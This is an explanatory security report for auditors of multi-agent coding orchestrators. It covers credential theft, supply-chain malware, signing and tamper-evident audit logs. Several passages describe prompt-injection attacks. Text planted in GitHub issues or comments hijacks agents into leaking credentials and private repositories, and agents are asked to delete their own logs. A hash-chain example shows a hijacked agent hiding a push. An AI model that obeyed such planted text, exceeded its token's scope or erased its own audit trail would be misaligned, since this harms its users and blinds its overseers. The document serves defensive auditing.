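Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects. In August 2025 attackers published poisoned versions that searched developers' computers for tokens and keys and posted the results in public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) counts 2,349 distinct secrets, about half of which still worked when the company checked. The next day the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, by GitGuardian's count.

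Ganesan writes that the secrets came from 1,079 developer machines, and GitGuardian's summary gives the same figure. But GitGuardian's detailed account gives 1,079 as the number of leak repositories that contained at least one secret, so that figure is at best an approximate count of machines.

The Nx malware also prompted AI tools on victims' computers to look for secrets. It tried this on 366 machines, and 95 produced the requested file. GitGuardian's analysis suggests that many of the models refused, but the malware's ordinary file search did not depend on them.

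Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and stole GitHub tokens and cloud keys. It had compromised over 500 packages by the time CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports a new wave in August 2026, which again spread through stolen publishing credentials.

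The researcher Aonan Guan gave the name "Comment and Control" to an attack on agents that run on GitHub's build servers. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how text in a title or comment could hijack three vendors' agents and make them reveal credentials through GitHub. The agents read strangers' text in the same environment where they had secrets and powerful tools.

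The vendors' responses illustrate the problem with safeguards inside the agent. Google added more instructions to the prompt. Anthropic blocked one command, "ps", which lists running programs and can print their environment variables. Guan objected that neither change altered what the agent could do with its remaining tools.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which researchers, using their own test account, planted instructions in a bug report in a public repository. They then asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the user's private repositories and put what it found, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad, into a public pull request (a proposed change that others can view). The agent could do this because of the scope of the token the user had given it, not because of a flaw in the code of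 GitHub's MCP server.

No incident in the table has missing attribution as its root cause. This class matters after an incident, because when five agents share one token, GitHub cannot record which of them pushed a bad change, or whether the developer did. Ganesan chose the incidents to illustrate distinct mechanisms, and some were researchers' demonstrations, so they do not show how common each class is.

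### What the MCP figures measure

According to figures from Skverer, cited by Ganesan, 88% of 5,205 open-source MCP servers need credentials, 53% rely on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth. Skverer works at Astrix Security, a company that sells credential management.

Skverer's team downloaded the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify them. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real MCP servers. Skverer estimates that the rest make up about 19% of the roughly 20,000 servers on GitHub, which implies a sample of about 3,800. The selection favoured projects with many stars.

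The model classified another 26.4% of servers as "unknown" because they mentioned credentials of no clear type. Added to the 53% using static secrets and the 8.5% using OAuth, this comes to about 88%, so the percentages appear to be shares of all servers. Among servers whose credential type the model could identify, static secrets outnumbered OAuth by about six to one. Skverer warns that the 88% is probably inaccurate, since the model may have counted READMEs that mention credentials only in passing. The study dates from October 2025, a few months after MCP adopted OAuth, and the share using OAuth may have grown since.

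Ganesan's other figures come from GitGuardian. In 2025 the company found 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. That number is a minimum, because GitGuardian can't automatically test many kinds of secret. The share of MCP configuration files that contain secrets is unknown, because nobody knows how many contain none. The survey also excludes files on private machines.

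Both studies support assuming, until the auditor has checked, that a young project's MCP servers hold long-lived keys in plain text, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a given orchestrator is to leak a token.

### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a separate process that holds secrets and uses them for an agent without showing them to it. Jin and colleagues built a prototype called CapSeal. If the developer used it for the GitHub token, an agent would open a pull request in the invoice repository like this:

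1. The agent's program connects to the broker over a local channel. The broker asks the operating system which process is at the other end, so the agent can't claim to be something else.
2. The agent names the secret it needs and the intended use, in this case opening pull requests in the invoice repository.
3. The broker compares this with the developer's rules, then grants the request, refuses it or asks the developer. If it grants the request, the agent receives a handle, a reference that works only in the current session and for a limited time.
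4. The agent sends the handle with the text of the pull request. It adds a sequence number, a random value and the time, which the broker uses to reject a copied request.
5. The broker checks the destination, the size and the structure of the request. It rejects any login details that the agent has supplied, adds the real token and sends the request to GitHub.
6. The broker strips credentials from GitHub's reply, returns the rest to the agent and records the transaction.

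Jin and colleagues assume that the operating system keeps processes apart and that the attacker has no administrator rights. A broker running under the developer's own account would violate the first assumption, so it needs a separate account, container or machine.

Maiti's deployment uses a simpler broker, a companion container next to each agent that holds all of that agent's keys. The agent sends its request to a local address, and the companion adds the right key and forwards the request to the model provider or to GitHub. The companion also limits how often the agent can send requests, where they can go and how large they can be.

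A program that returns the token on request is not a broker, even if its documentation calls it one. Git's credential helpers, for instance, supply a stored password to any program that requests it in the right format. This keeps the secret out of the repository, but the agent can still get it.

A broker also has to be the only route to the sensitive action. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested such a gateway with two agent runtimes while their built-in shell, file and web tools were still enabled. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never contacted the gateway. In the invoice example, one forgotten copy of the token in a shell profile would let an agent bypass the broker in the same way.

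Storing many secrets in one place also makes that place a more valuable target. GitGuardian reports that a bug at Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, exposed a token with control over more than 3,000 hosted servers and access to thousands of customers' keys. The developer's broker would hold only two secrets, so an attacker would gain much less from it, but it still needs updates and careful configuration.

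### What a broker lets through

An agent that cannot read a token can still misuse it by sending requests through the broker. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate rights on the wrong target. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth does not prevent this because the service checks only that the token is valid and has the right scope.

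The GitHub MCP demonstration would have worked even if a broker had held the same broad token and checked only the destination of each request. Reading a private repository and opening a pull request are both ordinary requests to GitHub, so the broker would have allowed them. The private data would have leaked even though the token stayed secret.

The broker therefore needs rules about what each request contains. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a typical permission such as "may send email" leaves out the recipient and the purpose. Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. That rule would have kept the agent that opened the public bug reports from then accessing the private repositories. It would also obstruct a developer whose fix spans two repositories.

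Kodathala measured a similar trade-off in a simulated banking task. The gateway blocked all seven harmful calls that hijacked agents made, but also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. Kodathala concedes two gaps. If an injected instruction asks for something the user is allowed to do, only the rules on content and frequency can block it. Several permitted requests can also combine to produce a result that nobody wanted.

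Like a sandbox, a broker that allows a bug fix will also allow a harmful change to the same repository, so someone still has to review the code.

### The GitHub token under three arrangements

Suppose a sentence planted in a bug report hijacks one of the five agents at 14:00, and the developer notices and stops the agent at 14:10. What the attacker gets depends on how the orchestrator handles the GitHub token. The table has two rows for the brokered call because the result depends so much on the broker's rules.

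| Arrangement | What the attacker gets | Where it works | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static token for every repository | A copy of the token, with read and write access to all of them | Any computer | Until the developer revokes the token |
| Token for the invoice repository, valid for one hour | A copy of the token, with access to that repository | Any computer | The rest of the hour |
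| Brokered call, broad token, no rules on content | No copy, but any request to any repository | Only through the hijacked agent | Ten minutes |
| Brokered call, only for reading the invoice repository and opening pull requests there | No copy, but the repository's code and the ability to propose changes | Only through the hijacked agent | Ten minutes |

Developers often revoke static tokens late. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. One reason is that developers copy a credential into build systems, containers and other repositories, then hesitate to revoke it because they don't know what will break.

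An expiring token stops working even if nobody notices it was stolen. The Nx attackers made private repositories public a day after collecting the tokens, when a one-hour token would already have expired. This is limited evidence for short expiry, because attackers who expected short-lived tokens could automate the publishing step and act within minutes.

GitHub issues one-hour tokens to registered apps, but an app obtains them with a private key that does not expire by itself. If the developer leaves this key where the agents can read it, the attacker can copy it and make new tokens at will. One goal of Ganesan's design is to keep any credential that can produce tokens out of the model's process. A broker or a second account is a suitable place for the key.

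The brokered call with a broad token is less safe than "no copy" suggests. A program can download a great deal of code in ten minutes, and a broker that forwards every request will let it. I would rather the developer keep a narrow token in a plain file than a broad one behind a permissive broker, at least if the other repositories matter more than the invoice export.

The table shows how long access lasts, but the damage can last longer. A commit pushed at 14:05 stays in the repository after the token expires. Stopping the agent may not end the hijacking either, because the agent may have saved the planted instruction in its memory, where the next session could read it.

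Narrowing the token's permissions should come first because it helps under every arrangement. A token with an expiry date has to be renewed periodically. A broker needs a separate account, a set of rules and some maintenance, and is most worthwhile for credentials whose permissions can't be narrowed, such as a model provider's key that can run up a bill.

### Checking credentials

The auditor starts by searching for secrets with a scanner that recognises common formats. The search covers the current code, the full version history (deleting a key in a later commit leaves it in the earlier one), container images, configuration files and logs. It should also cover commits written with agents. GitGuardian found that commits co-written by Claude Code leaked secrets about twice as often as the average in 2025, although the rate had fallen to the human level by December. The audit report should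 give the location of each secret and its last few characters, never the whole value.

Secret scanners miss credentials in unusual formats, and scanning files cannot show what goes into the model's prompt. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, found 1,708 security issues in 520 skills that leaked credentials, and debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the issues. A skill's author prints a key to check that it arrived, and the agent framework sends the model everything the skill prints. From there the key can reach the model provider, the stored conversation and the agent's next reply.

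An auditor can trace where secrets end up by giving a test installation of the orchestrator a fake credential with a distinctive value. The auditor runs a few ordinary tasks, including one that fails, then searches for that value in the messages sent to the model, the saved sessions, the agents' memory, the logs and any crash reports. Huang notes that OpenClaw redacts sensitive values from its logs by default, but that an operator can switch the redaction off.

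Next, the auditor lists every credential that the orchestrator or its agents can use, with its scope, its expiry and the tasks that need it. The auditor reads the scope and expiry from the issuing service's settings page, because the project's README may describe the token its author intended people to create rather than the one in use. A token that can write to forty repositories when its tasks involve only one is a finding, even if the token is stored securely.

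To find out who can use each secret, the auditor reads the permissions of the file that holds it and of the folder around that file. On Linux and macOS, mode 600 for the file and 700 for the folder keep out other ordinary accounts, but not agents that run under the owner's account. The auditor then has an agent's shell tool list the names of its environment variables, without their values, and compares the list with what the task needs. The auditor also checks the arguments of running programs for keys passed on the command line.

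If the project has a broker, the auditor uses the agent's account to try to read the broker's files and to reach GitHub without going through the broker. The auditor also sends the broker a request that its rules should refuse, such as a pull request in a different repository. If the broker forwards the request, the token may still be secret, but the auditor reports the failure as a scope problem.

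Finally, the auditor asks the developer to revoke one credential and issue a replacement, at a time when an interruption is acceptable. The auditor tries the old credential to confirm that it stopped working at once, then records how many places needed the new value, what broke unexpectedly, and how long the replacement took, since replacing a stolen credential will take at least that long.

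## Signing: messages, releases and skills

A private signing key is a credential like the developer's GitHub token, and anyone who copies it can produce data that other people will attribute to its owner. A signature is therefore useful only if the party it is meant to rule out can't get the key. When all the agents share one trust domain, signing messages between them achieves almost nothing, but signatures on software from outside can be valuable.

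### What a signature proves

The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. To sign a file, a program computes the file's hash, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can recompute the hash and check whether the signature matches it.

If a signature matches a public key, someone with the corresponding private key signed exactly this data. The match doesn't show that the data is safe or that the signer read it first. An attacker may have tricked the signer or stolen the key. The signature also stays valid when someone resends an old message, so systems that sign instructions usually add a timestamp and a single-use number. Whoever checks the signature also needs a reliable way to learn whose public key it is.

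Two simpler values look similar but prove less:

| Value | Who can produce it | Who can check it | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Anyone | Anyone | The data is the same as when someone computed the hash |
| Shared-key code, such as HMAC | Anyone with the shared secret | The same people | Someone with the secret produced this data |
| Signature | Anyone with the private key | Anyone with the public key | Someone with the private key signed this data |

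A hash on the same web page as a download offers little protection, because an attacker who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too. A hash recorded in the developer's own repository before the attack is much more useful. A shared-key authentication code lets two parties recognise each other's messages, but neither can prove to an outsider which of them wrote a given message.

An orchestrator might use these methods for five kinds of data:

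- messages between agents, such as a new line in the shared task file
- incoming webhooks, which are requests that an online service sends when something happens, such as a new bug report
- commits
- releases, both its own and those of the libraries it uses
- skills

Commit signatures are easy to misread when agents write the code. If the five agents sign with the developer's key, their changes carry the developer's signature even if the developer never read them. A separate key for the agents would distinguish their commits from the developer's, provided they can't use the developer's key.

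### Messages between agents that share an account

An auditor working through OWASP's entry on insecure communication between agents might recommend that each agent sign the lines it adds to the task file. The argument against such signatures has three premises:

1. A signature identifies one agent only if no other agent can use its key.
2. Programs under one operating-system account can use each other's keys.
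3. All five agents run under the developer's account.

Because all the agents share one trust domain, any agent can sign as any other. A valid signature would show only that a message came from somewhere in that domain, which the recipient already assumed.

Premise 1 follows from what a signature proves. Premise 2 holds even if a keychain or a security chip guards the key, because a hijacked agent can run the program that uses the key, as with the GitHub token. The agent could also edit the program that checks signatures, because that program runs under the same account. Premise 3 is the one the developer can change.

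Signatures wouldn't stop prompt injection either. An agent that has followed an instruction planted in a stranger's bug report still signs its next message with its own key, so the signature is valid. The recipient can verify which agent sent the message, but not that the bug report prompted it.

Confusion about who sent a message can still cause harm. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a case in OpenClaw, where one agent can send a prompt to another agent's session. OpenClaw stored these prompts as if a user had typed them, because model providers expect conversations to alternate between user and assistant, so the receiving model could not tell another agent's request from the operator's.

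The maintainers fixed this with a label instead of a signature. OpenClaw now records whether a message came from an outside user, another session or the system itself. It adds a short note to messages from other sessions before showing them to the model, and leaves those messages out when it builds the agent's long-term memory. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that outsiders can't forge the label because the software accepts only those three values. That check wouldn't by itself catch a message that carries the wrong one of the three, so an auditor should find out which code sets the label.

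Signing starts to help once the keys are in a different account from the agents. Suppose the agents run under a second account, while the dashboard and the task dispatcher stay under the developer's. The dashboard could sign each task, and the dispatcher could reject any task without a valid signature. A hijacked agent could still write to the task file but couldn't forge a task from the developer.

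On one machine, the operating system's own checks are usually simpler than signatures. The developer can make the task file writable only by the dashboard's account, and a program can use the operating system to check which account is at the other end of a local connection. Signatures are more useful when no single operating system can identify the sender, for example when messages travel between machines or wait in a queue that several parties can write to. Gas Town's Wasteland network, which passes work between separate installations, is a good candidate for signing.

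### Signing every operation

According to OpenClaw, people often misread its login as meaning that the gateway "needs per-message signatures on every frame to be secure" (a frame is one message on a WebSocket connection). The gateway checks callers only when they connect, but if the connection is encrypted, an outsider can't insert or alter frames afterwards. Someone who stole the gateway's token could open a new connection, and signatures probably wouldn't prevent this because the signing key would likely be stored beside the token.

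This reasoning is sound for one operator, or a team that accepts a shared trust domain, as long as the connection is local or encrypted. On an unencrypted network connection, an attacker between the endpoints could change the frames. The auditor should report that, but the obvious fix is to encrypt the connection.

Sharif (2026) takes the opposite position in *Agent Identity Framework*. The document is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress submitted to the body that publishes internet standards, and Sharif's company sells products in this field. It proposes an "agent passport", a signed credential that ties an agent's identity to its public key and names the authority that issued it. The agent would sign every operation separately, with a timestamp and a one-time number. Sharif argues that today's login standards identify the application but not the agent inside it that chose the action,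 so investigators can't tell which agent was responsible.

Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers in April 2026 and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against resent messages. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks these protections would have prevented.

The proposal makes most sense between organisations. A payment service that receives a request from another company's agent has good reason to want proof of who sent it and under whose authority. Sharif concedes that an agent signing with a key it generated itself gives the other party no basis for trust, so the framework needs an issuing authority. For the five coding agents, that authority would be the developer, whose private key would be in the account that all five share. The developer would have to separate the accounts before passports could help.

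### Incoming webhooks

Webhooks come from other organisations, so they need verification even in a single-trust-domain design. The route that receives them often has to be open to the internet, and anyone who finds it can send a request. Many services therefore attach a shared-key code, computed from the request and a secret they share with the orchestrator. The orchestrator recomputes the code and checks that it matches. A full signature isn't necessary, because the orchestrator doesn't have to prove to anyone else where the request came from.

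Suwansathit and colleagues describe two of the ten OpenClaw advisories on unverified incoming requests. The connection for Telnyx, a phone and messaging service, did not verify requests. The one for Twilio, a similar service, made an exception for requests from the local machine, an option its documentation described as "less secure". Such an exception is risky because many operators put a proxy in front of the gateway. If the proxy runs on the same machine, every request from the internet seems to come from 127.0.0.1 and skips verification. The maintainers fixed the Twilio flaw by deleting the exception.

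### The LiteLLM backdoor

The developer's agents also depend on code written by people who were never meant to be in the trust domain. LiteLLM is an open-source library that gives programs a single interface to many model providers. According to Help Net Security, CrewAI, DSPy and other agent frameworks use it. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two LiteLLM versions containing malware, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages.

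*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains how attackers probably published their own versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's build system ran a security scanner called Trivy without pinning its version, and the attackers had already compromised Trivy. The scanner ran in the same environment as the release process, which kept long-lived publishing credentials in environment variables. The attackers took the PyPI credential and uploaded their versions directly.

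According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also included a type of file that Python runs whenever it starts. Willison notes that installing this version was therefore enough to trigger the malware, even if no program imported LiteLLM.

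The source code on GitHub was clean throughout. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, points out that anyone who reviewed that code and assumed the published package matched it was wrong.

Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, and Willison cites an analysis that counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are the best guide because PyPI runs the registry and quarantined the packages. LiteLLM itself advised everyone who installed the package within a window of more than five hours to check their systems.

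PyPI also estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. It compared the download rate of the malicious versions, roughly 780 a minute, with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 a minute for all versions.

Signing the packages might not have helped. If LiteLLM had kept a signing key in the same environment as its PyPI credential, the attackers could have stolen both and signed the malware.

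### Malicious skills

ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for skills, let anyone upload by default, according to The Hacker News (2026). Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw installed skills without checking a signature or a hash.

The security firm Koi (2026) used an OpenClaw agent to help examine all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and a researcher confirmed each finding. Koi identified 341 malicious skills, about 12%, and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones, about 8%.

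Most of the skills in the campaign used the same trick. A skill for summarising videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section. This section told Windows users to download a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't look inside, and Mac users to paste a command into a terminal. Either step installed malware that stole passwords and keys. The skill often contained only instructions, so a scan of its files could miss the threat.

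Some skills did contain harmful code. Koi found two with working market-search functions, but one line of code around line 180 gave an attacker remote control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. Another skill posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside website.

Suwansathit and colleagues recommend signed skill archives, along with content review and labels that show the model which instructions come from third parties. A signature by ClawHub would let OpenClaw detect changes made after a skill left the marketplace. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that the attackers had registered as developers and uploaded the skills themselves, so signing wouldn't have excluded them.

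ClawHub later added automated scanning. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills between February and May that the marketplace had not blocked. One had 22 megabytes of padding in a text file, enough to exceed the size limits of many scanners. Another posed as a financial adviser and downloaded a list of products from its publisher's website before answering any question, so the publisher could change the recommendations at any time without changing the installed skill. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

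### Fifteen clean versions of postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service for sending email from software. In 2025 a developer published an MCP server on npm called postmark-mcp, the same name as Postmark's own project on GitHub. Koi found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied the developer on every email the agent sent, including password resets and invoices.

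Postmark calls the package an impersonation and says it had not published its MCP server on npm. Koi reports that the developer had used their real name and had a history of legitimate projects. The developer did not reply to Koi's questions but deleted the package, which did not protect people who had already installed it. Koi's estimate of 300 affected organisations is based on a guess that 20% of weekly downloads were in active use.

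The same developer published the fifteen clean versions and the harmful sixteenth. If they had signed all sixteen with the same key, every signature would have been valid, correctly confirming that the harmful version came from the developer users already trusted.

### Provenance, pinned versions and delayed updates

Provenance is verifiable information on where a piece of software came from and how it was built. It addresses the LiteLLM problem, in which the published package did not match the source. PyPI offers it through a system called Trusted Publishing, which also removes the need for a long-lived publishing credential:

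1. The maintainer tells PyPI once which repository and which workflow (an automated script on a service such as GitHub) may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived token that identifies the repository and the workflow.
3. PyPI checks that token and returns a short-lived credential for the upload.
4. The workflow creates a temporary signing key. Sigstore, a free signing service, issues a certificate that ties this key to the workflow's identity.
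5. The workflow signs a statement containing the package's name and hash, called an attestation. Sigstore records it in a public log, and PyPI publishes it beside the package.

Willison shows the certificate for one of his own packages. It lists the repository, the workflow file, the release tag and the commit from which GitHub built the package, so anyone can compare the package with that commit.

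SLSA is a specification for provenance records of this kind. Google's OSS Rebuild project uses its format for packages whose maintainers have not published provenance records themselves. It rebuilds popular packages from source code, compares the result with the published file and releases a provenance record if they match. Willison counted 9,513 packages in its records in July 2025, a small part of the three registries it covers.

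Provenance shows which code went into a package, not whether that code is good. An attacker who can change the source repository or the publishing workflow will get valid provenance for malware. PyPI therefore recommends that maintainers require a person to approve each publication, and avoid workflows that strangers can trigger.

Pinning means choosing an exact version of a dependency instead of accepting the newest. A lock file pins every dependency and records a hash of each file, so the installer can refuse a file that doesn't match. Pinning the version number alone gives less protection. Until July 2026, an attacker with a stolen credential could add a new file to an old PyPI release, and people who had pinned only its version number might have installed that file. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to an announcement Willison quotes.

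A delayed update, or cooldown, makes the installer ignore packages published in the last few days, so that others have time to find malware. PyPI gives three days as an example. The main Python and JavaScript installers now support cooldowns, including pip since version 26.1 in April 2026.

These measures would have had different effects in the three cases:

| Measure | LiteLLM | Malicious skills | postmark-mcp |
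|---|---|---|---|
| Author's signature | Only if the attackers couldn't also reach the signing key | No, because the attackers were the authors | No, because the author added the harmful line |
| Provenance, checked against the expected repository | Yes, if the installer refused packages without it | No, because attackers could publish from their own repositories | Only if users had insisted on Postmark's own repository, which would have ruled out all sixteen versions |
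| Pinned version with a hash | Yes, for anyone pinned to a clean version | No, because the skills were malicious from the start | Yes, until the user chose to update |
| Three-day delay | Yes | Unlikely, because some skills stayed available for weeks | No |

LiteLLM's own Docker image is direct evidence for pinning dependencies. It used fixed versions, and LiteLLM reports that the image's users were not affected.

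The three-day delay would have worked for LiteLLM partly by luck. Trend Micro explains that a bug made the malware copy itself endlessly and crash the machine. FutureSearch describes itself as the first to report the malware to PyPI in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Without the bug, the malware might have stayed hidden for longer than three days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the harmful version of postmark-mcp to 17 September 2025. The public record of that malware, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September, six days after a three-day delay would have ended.

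Delays also hold back security fixes. A three-day wait for every update would have left Langflow's users exposed to the attacks that began within a day. PyPI recommends combining a delay with a scanner that reports known flaws, and the update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the delay for security updates by default.

Willison summarises the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda's survey of 18 attacks on open-source projects in 2024 and 2025. About five began with the theft of a long-lived credential of a kind that Trusted Publishing makes unnecessary. In three, a maintainer handed the project to someone untrustworthy, whose releases would have carried valid signatures. Limiting what the software can reach after installation is a better protection against cases like these and against malicious skills.

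### Checking releases, installers, skills and webhooks

For the orchestrator's own releases, the auditor asks who can publish and looks for a long-lived publishing credential in the build system. If there is one, the auditor checks what else runs in that environment, since a scanner or test library there could steal it. The auditor also compares the latest published package with the tagged source code, as LiteLLM did for its earlier versions after it was attacked. The auditor asks for an explanation of any version on the registry that has no matching GitHub release. Willison noticed such a mismatch in both the LiteLLM attack and a similar one on Axios, a widely used JavaScript library.

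To find out whether the installer verifies hashes, the auditor changes one in the lock file on a test machine and runs the installation, which should fail. If the project has no lock file, or one without hashes, the auditor records that. The output of "pip freeze" looks like a lock file but contains only package names and version numbers. Start-up commands for MCP servers need a separate check, because a command without a version number may download new code each time the server starts.

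If the project publishes signatures, the auditor should verify one, using a public key from a source that an attacker couldn't easily change. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images and recommends taking the key from a specific commit, because a tag can be moved to different content and a commit hash can't.

The auditor checks where each skill came from, whether updates install automatically, and whether anything records the approved version. Editing a harmless word in an installed skill on a test machine will show whether the orchestrator detects the change. The auditor also looks in the skill's instructions for steps that download something, since a hash of the skill does not cover what it fetches later. Unit 42 suggests comparing a skill's network connections with its documentation.

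The auditor lists the webhook routes in the source code, because OpenClaw's maintainers report getting findings about Discord routes that don't exist. On a test installation, each route should reject a request with no signature or code, a request with a wrong one, and a valid request whose text the auditor has changed. The auditor repeats these tests through the proxy and from the local machine, where exceptions to the checks are most likely. The auditor also resends an old valid request to see whether an attacker who captured it could trigger the same action again.

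Unsigned messages between agents are a finding only if they cross accounts, machines or organisations and the recipient has no other reliable way to identify the sender. If all the agents share one account, the auditor should report the shared account instead, because signatures would not fix it.

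## Audit trails: what a log can and cannot prove

Because GitHub can't tell the five agents' pushes apart, the orchestrator's log may be the only evidence of which agent did what. How far the developer can rely on it depends on what it records and who can change it.

### Debugging logs, audit trails and tamper evidence

A debugging log helps programmers fix the software. It contains whatever they chose to print, often as free text, and the program can safely delete it after a week. An audit trail records who did what, when and on whose authority, completely enough to reconstruct events. A tamper-evident audit trail also lets a reader detect later changes, though it can't prevent them.

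Projects can call different kinds of log an "audit log", so an auditor has to look at the contents. For example, the line "git push: ok, 212 ms" helps someone investigating slow pushes, but it doesn't show a developer which repository changed. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) would call this push "covered" but not "recoverable", because the log mentions it without enough detail to reconstruct it.

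A useful record of an agent's action needs seven fields. In this example, a planted sentence has led one of the five agents to push a change to the payments repository:

| Field | Example | What the developer can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:12 UTC | The order of events, and which entries in other records match |
| Agent | Agent 3, session 88 | Which session to stop and whose memory to inspect |
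| Operator | The developer, through the dashboard | Whose authority the agent was using |
| Tool | git push | What kind of action it was |
| Full arguments | Repository "payments", branch "main", the commit's hash | What to undo |
| Authorisation | Task 41, no approval prompt | Whether anyone had permitted the action |
| Result | Accepted | Whether the action took effect |

Log designers tend to underrate the importance of recording an action's arguments. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity lists seven minimum fields for audit records, including the action requested, but leaves out arguments such as an email's recipient. Nian and colleagues prove that one missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check. For example, if a log omits the repository, nobody can use it to check the rule that agents push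 only to the invoice repository, however many pushes it records.

The log should also include refused and failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe a case where a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent then rewrites it and sends it with a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did its job normally or found a way around the policy.

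*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adds to the log the sources an agent read, with a hash of each, and the versions of the skills it had loaded. The list of sources is especially valuable after a prompt injection because investigators can use it to trace the planted text. The paper leaves the model's reasoning out of the log, partly because model providers may prohibit logging it.

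Storing these values as separate fields also makes them easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a simulated log and looked for the safety check that had evaluated it. A text search returned 79 lines, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just the right entry. They designed both the log and the searches, so the difference may not be as large in real incidents.

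### Agents that empty their own logs

A log has integrity if its entries haven't changed since the software wrote them. Pirch and colleagues tested this with two of their sixteen attacks on OpenClaw-style agents. In one, they gave the agent a secret, which ended up in its session log, and then asked it over chat to delete the log's contents. This worked on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw but not on Nanobot, which was running in its sandbox. In the other, the agent's task was to empty the audit log. OpenClaw and NemoClaw failed this test, which did not apply to the other two.

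Using GPT-5.5, a more capable model, made OpenClaw much more resistant overall, but both attacks on its logs still worked. A model may treat a request to clear a log as routine maintenance but a request to overwrite the agent's code as suspicious.

Pirch and colleagues report that most agents write their log to a simple file that any skill or tool can overwrite. They recommend that only the agent's runtime be able to write to the log, and that the storage be append-only, meaning that new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed. Linux can mark a single file as append-only, and only an administrator can remove the mark. This takes little effort and helps even when the agents share the developer's account, provided that the account can't gain administrator rights without a password. A hijacked agent could still add false lines.

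### A hash chain worked by hand

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. Each entry includes a hash computed from its own text and the previous entry's hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy rule shows the principle. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of letters in the entry and keeps the last two digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

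| Entry | Text | Letters | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read bug report | 13 | 7 × 0 + 13 = 13 | 13 |
| 2 | edit export script | 16 | 7 × 13 + 16 = 107 | 07 |
| 3 | push to payments | 14 | 7 × 7 + 14 = 63 | 63 |
| 4 | send closing message | 18 | 7 × 63 + 18 = 459 | 59 |

Suppose the hijacked agent wants to hide the push and changes entry 3 to "push to invoice". The new text has 13 letters, so its hash should be 7 × 7 + 13 = 62, but the log still contains 63. Anyone who recomputes the chain will notice. If the agent also replaces 63 with 62, the mismatch moves to entry 4, whose hash should now be 52 (from 7 × 62 + 18 = 452) but is still 59.

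But the agent can also replace 59 with 52. All four entries then pass the check, and the log shows a harmless push. Anyone who can write to the log can also rebuild the chain, because the calculation involves no secret.

A rebuilt chain can be detected only if someone else holds a checkpoint, an earlier hash kept where the agent can't change it. If the developer had emailed the original final hash, 59, to an account the agents can't use, the developer could detect the change by comparing it with the new final hash, 52. A checkpoint protects only the entries before it, so if the developer had last saved a hash after entry 2, the agent could rewrite entries 3 and 4 without detection. Deleting entries from the end also leaves a valid, shorter chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues changed or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, and a plain hash chain caught nine of the ten.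 It missed the last entry because no later hash depended on it.

The toy rule is easy to get around, since "push to invoices" has as many letters as "push to payments". With a real hash function, finding two texts with the same hash is impractical.

Completeness, meaning that nothing is missing, is a separate property. Suppose the orchestrator never logs the push. The log then has three entries, with the hashes 13, 07 and 67 (from 7 × 7 + 18). The chain is valid and ends in 67, which is also the checkpoint the developer receives. No later check of this log will reveal the push, because the log never had an entry for it.

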